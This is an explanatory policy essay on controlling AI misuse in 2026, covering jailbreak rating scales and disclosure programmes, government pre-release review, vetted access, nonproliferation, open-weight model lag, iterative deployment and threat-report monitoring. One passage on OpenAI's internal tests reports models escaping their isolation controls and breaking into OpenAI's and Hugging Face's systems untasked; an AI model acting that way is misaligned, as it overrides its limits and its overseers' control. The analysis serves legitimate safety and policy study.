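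By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would also rate zero. Anthropic thus proposed a scale on which its main defence in the dispute would have been decisive. That doesn't make the scale wrong, since a jailbreak that gives attackers only what they already have does little harm. But the rating depends largely on which tools the jailbroken model is compared with. If a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would get a lower rating, even though the total danger had risen. Someone other than the developer should choose the comparison tools, and a government using the scale should also record how dangerous the unlocked ability is regardless of what other tools can do.

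Anthropic has also invited researchers to report jailbreaks that affect Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls this markedly more transparent than usual, but criticises the programme for leaving out other subjects, such as biological weapons. Most companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes entirely, and a common scale will be of little use if researchers have nowhere to report what they find.

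### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned to release them to everyone, but at the government's request it first offered them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration wanted to approve customers case by case so that intelligence agencies could identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got access.

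In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the strongest model in the series did not reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. The model found bugs in two web browsers' code but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. But on one test of exploiting software flaws, it roughly matched Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for the public, while writing only about a third as much text. A competitor had come this close within three months, which shows that a baseline set by the best available model can move very quickly.

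OpenAI complied, but said this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, and the public got the models the next day. The short delay let OpenAI test its safeguards on real users before everyone had access. But the government had also decided, without a published rule, who could use a commercial product first.

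### Government access before release

The official basis for such requests is an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the action against Anthropic. It told agencies to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have required licensing without authority from Congress.

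Critics argue that the framework works as a licensing system anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, called it a de facto involuntary approval regime in a June 26 post, *What Should Be Done* (2026). The liberal Center for American Progress made the same case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), arguing that the export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to any company that declines a "voluntary" request.

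Kessler's testimony supports this interpretation. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main product in an evening is not really free to refuse to cooperate. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that after the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity.

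It is less clear that the threat would survive in court. The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters that require a licence for particular exports, such as chips for certain Chinese buyers. No earlier letter had barred every foreign national from a product, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Experts told Reuters that export rules do not cover remote access, which is how people use Anthropic's models. Kessler acknowledged that the letter did not get the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

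Few of the critics object to government control itself. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Under both proposals, officials with classified knowledge could still test a model before criminals can, which is the main benefit of early access.

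Secrecy is the weakest part of the present system. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by September. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has seen it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes how the administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. Some technical details could help attackers and should stay secret. But the government could publish the level of ability that triggers a review, the baseline it uses and the residual risk it accepts without revealing how to break a safeguard. Without that information, outsiders can't check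 whether the government treats equally dangerous models from different companies alike.

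## Restricting who gets access

The filters around Fable 5 have to infer from a conversation whether the user is a thief or the owner of the network. Anthropic tried to settle that question before the first conversation with Mythos 5 by giving access only to trusted organisations.

Identity checks are the mildest way to limit access. A company asks who its customers are and compares the answers with lists of known scammers, suspected terrorists or organisations under trade restrictions, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. A vetted-user programme goes further, opening certain abilities only to people who can show they need them, such as virologists at a recognised institute. Both methods require *structured access*, in which users send requests to a model on the company's servers and never hold a copy. Companies can withhold a model's weights permanently or, as OpenAI did with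 GPT-2 in 2019, temporarily. Governments can also restrict the chips that people need to train and run models.

Vetting gives a company information that isn't in the text of a request, but it doesn't always identify who should have access. A virologist at a state weapons laboratory could pass because their credentials are real. Someone without credentials can rent access from a person who passed, as the dating-app studio did through resellers. Vetting also turns away some people who deserve access, such as an independent researcher or the one technician who looks after a small hospital's computers.

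### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*: nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. Their formula for weighing a safeguard has a factor that a filter which blocks outright can do without, but it matters a great deal for access. In full, the formula is

(misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ benefit per use) × (share of misuses affected ÷ share of uses affected) × (effect on each affected misuse ÷ effect on each affected use)

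and a result above 1 favours the restriction.

Suppose 10,000 people want to use a model's virology features, 10 of them to do harm, and the company asks everyone for proof that they work in a laboratory. The check affects every user, so the third factor is 1. Suppose also that paperwork and waiting reduce the benefit to honest users by 5%, while the check prevents 80% of the harm because most would-be attackers have no proof to show. The last factor is then 80 ÷ 5, or 16, and the check is worth having if one misuse does more than about 62 times as much harm as one legitimate use does good. If the company withdrew the features from everyone instead, the last factor would be 1 and the break-even point would rise to 999.

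The 80% figure is the weakest part of this calculation. A check that stops 80% of attackers may prevent much less than 80% of the harm, because the attackers most able to start an epidemic are also the most likely to work in a laboratory, and so to pass the check.

Anderljung and Hazell's three conditions for prevention in advance (weak later measures, large harm, and a way to spare most legitimate users) also apply to restricting access. For example, cities are hard to defend against nuclear weapons, and governments would rather not depend on the threat of retaliation, so they try to stop most others from getting the weapons.

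Large harm can mean two things. The harm may outweigh the benefits, as with DeepNude or a program built to strip watermarks from AI-generated images, and then a restriction that makes the program useless is acceptable. Or the benefits may be greater overall but the harm still terrible, as with drug-discovery software that can also design poisons, and then it is worth putting a lot of resources into a restriction that doesn't hinder honest users.

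Anderljung and Hazell suggest that, when restricting access, companies judge users by many outputs instead of one, and keep the details of their detection methods private so that users can't easily evade detection.

Anderljung and Hazell propose that the owner of the drug-discovery program keep it on the owner's servers, block compounds above some level of toxicity, log who generated what, and approve exceptions for people working on antidotes. The researchers who generated the 40,000 toxic molecules built their program from public data and software, so a capable chemist could do the same. Anderljung and Hazell answer that it is still better if fewer people can do it. That is right for poisons, where each additional capable person adds to the danger. They are more cautious about restrictions against phishing, because a filter can't tell a swindler's email from a marketing agency's, so they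 mainly want companies to keep logs and investigate customers who repeatedly produce suspicious text. None of these measures work if the customer can download an equally good model and run it at home.

### The case for nonproliferation

Some people therefore want to keep dangerous models from spreading at all. They borrow the word *nonproliferation* from nuclear weapons policy, and use it for keeping a dangerous capability out of most hands by restricting models, chips or knowledge. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, disagrees with them but sets out their reasoning fairly. In outline, the argument that Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, reconstructs has five steps:

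1. AI is becoming more capable, including at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point, these abilities could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon.
3. There are enough people in the world who want to do such things that some will try.
4. Society can't reliably prevent such attacks at present, and a single one could kill thousands or millions of people.
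5. The only way to manage this risk is therefore a strict nonproliferation regime that prevents widespread access to the models.

Toner accepts the first four steps. She cites *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) as an unusually clear statement of the fifth. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies companies with training data. Their nonproliferation strategy has three parts.

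*Compute security* means treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Anyone selling them would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also estimate its location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. The chip could shut down if someone had smuggled it abroad or if it had not received a periodic authorisation.

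*Information security* means guarding the weights and the research behind them. Hendrycks and his co-authors want protection good enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not necessarily a superpower's spies. Stopping those spies could take years and would drive out foreign staff, and they note that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They consider the public release of weights potentially far worse than theft by a rival state, because terrorists could get them too. They propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

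*AI security* covers the models that companies do offer to the public. It includes trained refusals and filters, and identity checks that would let a real virologist bypass them. A user who lost access for attempting a jailbreak would have to defeat the identity check again before the next attempt, which would make it harder to keep trying until one worked. Hendrycks and colleagues would also presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause significant harm. This would give developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards without a licensing system.

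These access restrictions depend on each other. An identity check does little if anyone can download the model's weights, and a ban on publishing weights does little if a hostile group can buy enough chips to train its own model.

### A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper

Toner's objection to the fifth step begins with a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is the most capable models at a given time. Building these takes enormous clusters of chips, so few organisations can do it and a government can watch those few. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the American power grid. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but reproducing it soon costs much less. A policy against terrorist misuse has a fixed-capability target, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good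 enough, not the best one.

She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective. AI has developed in this way, though nuclear technology has not.

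Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured part of this decline. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 13-fold a year. If a task costs C dollars today, its cost after t years at that rate is

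C ÷ 13ᵗ

The 2025 paper *The Price of Progress* has a lower estimate, a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. For a task that costs $10,000 today, the difference looks like this:

| | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| After one year | $770 | $2,000 |
| After two years | $59 | $400 |
| After three years | $5 | $80 |

Even at the slower rate, a task that only an organisation could afford is within reach of a teenager in three years.

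Prices don't fall at a constant rate. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The tests don't cover hacking or virology, where prices may fall at a different rate.

More importantly, these are the costs of using a model, not of training one. A lower price doesn't by itself help a terrorist who uses a model on a company's server, because the company's filters still apply. It matters once he has the weights, because then the only remaining barrier is the cost of running the model, and cheaper use generally means less hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A government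 that wanted to keep a particular ability from everyone by controlling chips would therefore have to start tracking the chips in gaming computers about a year after the ability first appeared.

Toner thinks chip controls can still limit how many organisations assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier model may require, though they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. She also considers the reply that the frontier is what matters, because defenders with the best models can beat attackers with older ones. She thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but somebody still has to build and install the defences.

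Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to Toner than she suggests. They write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, although she describes their aim as preventing the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. Toner also favours limited delays, to lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time available to prepare defences. They still disagree about how much control a delay justifies. Licensing every high-end chip and building a location check into each one would require a large, lasting system of control to gain a limited amount of time.

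### How long the delay lasts

The length of the delay depends mostly on how soon someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated this by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

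The lag is longer for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and reported in December that it was broadly unchanged.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability because the frontier moves quickly. By Raschka's measure, the earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a British and American study of hacking ability in July, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. Someone limited to open-weight models that month was much less dangerous than someone with the best closed ones.

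That advantage didn't last. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models were about equally good at attacking three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to its trusted organisations on June 9. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on November 4. Judging by these three networks, anyone could download this level of hacking ability just under five months after Anthropic had restricted it.

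The delay is somewhat longer if counted from when an ability first exists, since, as Raschka points out, companies may have had private models at these levels before releasing anything. Both models failed to complete the institute's hardest network, so they may not be equally capable at every kind of attack.

Companies may have already crossed the virologist red line for biology. Today's best open-weight models are far more capable in general than o3, which outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions. Troubleshooting is only part of a virologist's work, but by that test companies have probably already published weights that cross the line, and no treaty can withdraw them.

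### What downloading does to safeguards

A downloaded model runs without the classifiers, account checks and monitoring on the company's servers. It keeps its trained refusals, but the company can no longer repair them, and anyone can weaken them by training the model a little further. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's refusals while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

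Licences don't help much either. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can study and alter a model in ways that no company's interface allows. Open models can also help defend against attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital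 can't. They may both be right, since Hugging Face employs engineers of a kind most hospitals lack.

American policy has so far focused mainly on models that are easier to control. As of August 2026, the White House framework for reviewing models before release reportedly did not cover open-weight models. If that is still so, officials can delay a model that its maker could monitor and withdraw, but the framework gives them no say over open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

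### Opening models by degrees

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, think the choice between open and closed models is too crude. They propose a tiered approach in which developers open a model as far as they can show is safe.

| Risk shown by testing | Who gets what |
|---|---|
| Low | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a safety threshold, but with clear scientific benefit | Only approved researchers can download the weights, or researchers use the model in a closed environment (a *sandbox*) without holding a copy |
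| Too high for any safe form of openness | Nobody outside gets the weights |

Their examples for the middle tier come from medicine. Collections such as the UK Biobank hold health and genetic data that could harm people if leaked, so they share it only with researchers who have applied and agreed to security rules. Independent bodies such as the AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds for AI, with help from specialists in weapons and infrastructure. Without common thresholds, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes something similar. Özcan and colleagues cite 2025, when Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk and DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general tests.

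The tiers improve on a simple ban because they let most open models continue as before. The approved download is the least convincing part. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online. Everyone who copies a leaked model gets its full capabilities, so one careless recipient can undo the restriction. A sandbox avoids this problem, but researchers can do less with it and somebody has to pay for the computers.

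Weights that stayed safe after release would be a better solution. Özcan and colleagues describe attempts to make safeguards resist further training, to lock weights so that only authorised users can modify them, and to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. They consider all three promising but immature. If one proved reliable, developers could move many models from the middle tier to the open one.

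The tiers also bind only the developers who accept them. If a Chinese company publishes its best model, the middle tier no longer restricts access to that level of ability, whatever European or American developers have agreed.

### Liberty and the power of the state

The objections so far concern whether access controls work. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the controls would also be dangerous if governments tried hard enough to make them work. They wrote the essay in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that the risks of AI justify "extraordinary" government action.

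They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has three features. It restricts people because of harm that officials expect but nobody has yet demonstrated. It burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, such as the company that makes a tool and its honest users. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. They don't rule out such interventions, but think each feature raises the standard of justification. The order against Fable 5, which came after the essay, had all three features.

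Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls on access to AI to expand. Chip export rules do little to stop an AI capability from spreading when people can download a model of similar power a few months later. A government serious about nonproliferation would next have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps license each new release, and possibly limit where researchers may travel or work. Officials could also apply the same powers to the next powerful digital technology. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop.

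Their main precedent is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. In the 1990s the American government feared that criminals would use it to escape the police. It restricted the export of encryption software, proposed that all such software include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the code of an encryption method on T-shirts to show the absurdity of treating text as a weapon. Courts and later officials eventually removed most of the restrictions. Online banking and shopping now depend on encryption, so everyone would have been less secure if the controls had succeeded.

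Encryption is a good precedent for hacking tools, since people who defend networks need the same abilities as people who attack them. It is a weaker one for pathogens. Encryption may hide a crime from the police, but they can still find witnesses, trace payments or seize a phone, whereas an investigation cannot stop a pandemic. And few people need help making a virus more contagious, while nearly everyone needs encryption to keep their bank account secure.

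Kapoor and Narayanan also mention cases that turned out differently. After terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted a large expansion of federal surveillance. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covers only people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. Under that version, chemistry teachers don't risk prosecution for teaching, but the authorities must prove what someone knew, which they can often do only after an attack.

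Supporters of access controls can reply that a delay of months is worth having even if it can't be permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree. They say good testing before release could give defenders more time, and restricting the most advanced systems may help in the short run. They regard Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, as important but insufficient.

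How much a delay is worth depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose that a new model would let criminals carry out ten serious network intrusions a month, and that defenders need five months of work to halve that number. Over five years the totals would be:

| | Intrusions in five years |
|---|---|
| No delay, and defenders start work at once | 325 |
| Five-month delay, but defenders start only when attacks begin | 300 |
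| Five-month delay, and defenders start work at once | 275 |

If defenders use the delay to prepare, it prevents twice as many intrusions, but that is still only 50 of the 325. A permanent licensing system would be hard to justify on these numbers. A temporary restriction like the one on Mythos 5 is easier to justify, because it delays public access to one model by a few months and a company can lift it when an open-weight model matches the restricted one.

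Five months is too short to develop and stockpile most of what would be needed against an engineered virus. But during each month without widespread access, fewer people can start a pandemic. That is a reason to keep restricting the most dangerous biological help on closed models even after an open-weight model offers something similar, since some attackers won't find the open model or manage to run it well. A narrow restriction like this, with vetted access for virologists, doesn't require a register of gaming chips or a government licence for every model.

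## Learning from real use: release, monitoring and correction

A company discovers many kinds of abuse only by watching people use its model, so it can learn less about abuse if it limits who may use the model. Supporters of iterative deployment therefore see release itself as a way to make AI safer. OpenAI is the best-known defender of this view, and its argument has four premises.

### The argument for iterative deployment

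The argument starts from the limits of laboratory tests. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, but conceded a few weeks later, in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory.

On this view, real use reveals abuse that nobody thought to test for. The best evidence comes from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020. The company had mainly feared political disinformation, and it limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company caught hundreds of actors misusing the model, many in ways it hadn't expected or hadn't expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. A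 trial showed that the length limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater risk. Laboratory tests could hardly have revealed this pattern of misuse, which depended on what people wanted from the model.

Another premise is that early systems do only modest harm, so a company's mistakes with them are tolerable. GPT-3 began with a small group of users, and on this view some spam about miracle cures is acceptable because it helps the company learn how people break the rules. In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* extended this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, but now expected a series of gradually more useful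 systems, each only somewhat more dangerous than the one before.

The harm is no longer so small. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, so the affiliates used weaker ones. When Anthropic learns from such a case, the harm falls on the passengers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

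The last premise behind OpenAI's conclusion that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" is that lessons carry over from one system to the next. If they don't, the company has exposed people to harm and learned little that helps with the model it should worry about most.

Release can also reduce the time available for learning. The blogger thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that ChatGPT set off a surge of spending on AI and turned OpenAI into a product company. OpenAI could learn from ChatGPT's users, but the release also helped bring forward the next systems from OpenAI and its competitors.

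### The quarrel over GPT-2

Both sides cite OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as a precedent. The model, announced in February, could write several coherent paragraphs but often drifted into nonsense after that. OpenAI feared misuse, so it withheld the full model and published a much smaller version. Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI published larger versions during the year and the full model in November, and no serious wave of misuse followed.

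In its March 2025 post, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as a system it had treated with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. It traced this caution to the old belief that AGI would arrive all at once. On that view, a company could prepare only by practising on weak systems, handling them as though they were dangerous.

Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, helped decide how to release GPT-2 and later headed OpenAI's policy research. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes his criticism of the company after he left. He considered the GPT-2 release an early case of iterative deployment because OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of that caution depended on expecting a leap in AI.

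His larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist, so that the company would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

Brundage is right about the history, but GPT-2's proving harmless doesn't settle whether the caution was excessive. Suppose a sensible person in February 2019 saw a 5% chance that the full model would set off a flood of automated propaganda, and thought a staged release would prevent it. Waiting was worthwhile if the flood would do more than 20 times as much damage as the delay, even though the wait would look unnecessary afterwards in 19 cases out of 20. A company that demanded strong evidence of danger before delaying would release the model immediately in all 20 cases, including the one that led to the flood.

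thezvi also defends the staged release, on the grounds that a company should test whether a model is harmless while it can still turn the model off. That is a good principle, but GPT-2 is an imperfect example of it. Anyone could download the versions that OpenAI published, so the company could have withheld the larger ones but couldn't have recalled the smaller ones.

### What changed in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI had become more cautious again. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, gave two reasons. One was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. The other was an accident during internal tests of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls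 meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error.

The accident was misalignment, since no user intended it. But it still weakens the argument for iterative deployment, which assumes that a model begins to affect the outside world when it is released. In this case, an unreleased model got into another company's computers.

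In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. The same month, OpenAI said it would support international methods for deciding when AI development should slow or stop, and cited its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution".

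OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, applies defence in depth to research and internal use as well as to public release. According to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), the company trains models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if its monitors detect that a model has gone online. For research runs, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

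OpenAI still supports learning from experience. In its October policy paper, it asks governments to set safeguards now, learn from what happens and strengthen the rules. But its view of release has changed. In March 2025 it presented release mainly as good for safety. By late 2026 it wanted safeguards to begin in training and accepted that evidence might be a reason to stop. The later position is closer to the one it held in 2023, when it promised to become more cautious as models became more capable. It also goes some way towards meeting thezvi's condition that iterative deployment is good only if a company uses it partly to work out when to stop.

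### From detection to a better safeguard

Once a model is in use, a company corrects its safeguards in a cycle. It detects suspicious activity through classifiers, its own investigators or outside tips. It investigates by linking accounts that share habits, files or internet addresses, and by trying to identify who runs them. It bans the accounts, and sometimes the organisation behind them. It shares findings, such as web addresses and the names of fake profiles, with other companies and the authorities. Finally, it uses the case to retrain its classifiers or change what they detect.

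A social network usually sees propaganda after someone has posted it, but a company that makes AI models can sometimes see it being planned. Propagandists use Claude to choose targets and write drafts, so Anthropic can sometimes stop an operation before it begins. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic rates the reach of most such operations on a scale from 1 (confined to one community on one platform) to 6.

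A Russian-speaking man in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare pro-Russian stories for a local radio station and told it to make them read as though no AI had written them. Most of the text looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic found him only after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner network, a Russian mercenary organisation. By then the station was broadcasting such material every day and other local outlets were carrying it, so Anthropic rated the operation 4. It banned the account and built automatic detection for similar behaviour. The ban removed his access to Claude, but the station, which had existed since 2017, could still broadcast.

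In a Kenyan operation, one person had Claude write political posts in batches of 50, worded to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary citizens. OpenAI had noticed a repeat offender on its own service and told Anthropic, which found the account and removed it. Anthropic rated the operation 1 because it saw no sign that the posts had reached real people.

Anthropic found the third case itself. A man in rural Bangladesh ran a program that called Claude to invent news in fixed batches, for videos aimed at villagers who read little. He rotated through 29 accounts to avoid detection and produced at least 1,500 headlines. The case was rated 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms. Anthropic expects him to come back under new names, so it built detection around his working habits, which are harder to change than an email address.

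Anthropic's own staff or systems found seven of the nine influence operations in the report, and tips from outsiders led to the other two. One of those two, the radio operation, has the highest rating of any that Anthropic scored, so Anthropic missed at least one serious case until outsiders reported it.

The retraining step is easiest to follow for hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. They compared each account's activity with a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. Most used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 had it write malicious software. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but those accounts scored about ten points above average, and no other technique was as good a sign of a dangerous user. Anthropic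 responded by extending its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques associated with high scores. It also began using a programme for vetted security staff to handle requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender.

### What threat reports cannot show

A company can describe only the misuse it caught. Anthropic says that its published cases are the most notable and novel, not typical, and that it can see little of an influence operation once the material leaves Claude. Guru and colleagues also selected the 832 accounts, choosing ones they had enough detail about. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much misuse there is, or what share of it the company misses.

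This makes trends hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In principle, it could explain the whole rise. In the following invented example, there are 1,000 lower-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers in each half of the year, so the danger doesn't change.

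| | Lower-risk attackers caught | Higher-risk attackers caught | Higher-risk share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) | 33% |
| Second half | 400 (40%) | 510 (51%) | 56% |

Detection would have had to improve by a factor of about two and a half in six months to produce this result, so better detection probably isn't the whole explanation. But the published figures don't rule out that it is.

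Reports also don't show what happens to people after a ban. The Kenyan operator had returned to OpenAI's service and was also using Claude, which suggests that losing an account is only a nuisance for some users. Others may give up, but they leave no trace for a company to report. If a banned swindler moves to another model and cheats as many people as before, the ban has ended his misuse of one service without reducing the harm.

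Companies could estimate how much they miss by checking tips against their own records. Suppose a company finds 300 abusive accounts itself in a year, and outsiders report 40, of which it already knew about 10. It had found a quarter of the accounts the outsiders reported. If it found a quarter of all abusive accounts, the total would be

300 × 40 ÷ 10 = 1,200

Together, the company and the outsiders know of 330 of these, so about 870 remain unseen. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. The method assumes the two searches are independent. The true total is higher than the estimate if both searches tend to find careless users, and lower if outsiders concentrate on cases the company is bad at spotting.

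A company can also stage misuse to test its monitoring. If testers run 50 realistic operations without telling the monitoring team, and the team catches 35, it detects about 70% of operations of that kind. The result is weak evidence about methods the testers didn't think of. Outsiders should run such tests, because a company has an incentive to make them easy. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a possible start, a November 2026 programme in which METR and three other research organisations evaluate the company's safeguards and monitoring from inside.

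Companies could check whether banned users move to other companies by comparing scrambled versions of the phone numbers or payment details behind banned accounts and publishing how many appear at more than one company. The number would be too low, since careful offenders change both, but it would give a first estimate.

Measuring whether harm fell requires data from where it happens. Anyone can record the station in Bangui and check whether it broadcasts less propaganda after the ban. For fraud, a company could first use a new detection method on a random half of its accounts, then ask banks and dating sites how many scams they traced to each half. Delaying protection for the other half would be acceptable for a harm that a refund can partly repair, but not for help with a pathogen.

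### The price of watching

All of this requires companies to store and review people's conversations. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, lawsuits and affairs. Stored conversations can leak, and governments can demand them. Most people whom a filter flags have done nothing wrong, but company staff may still read their conversations.

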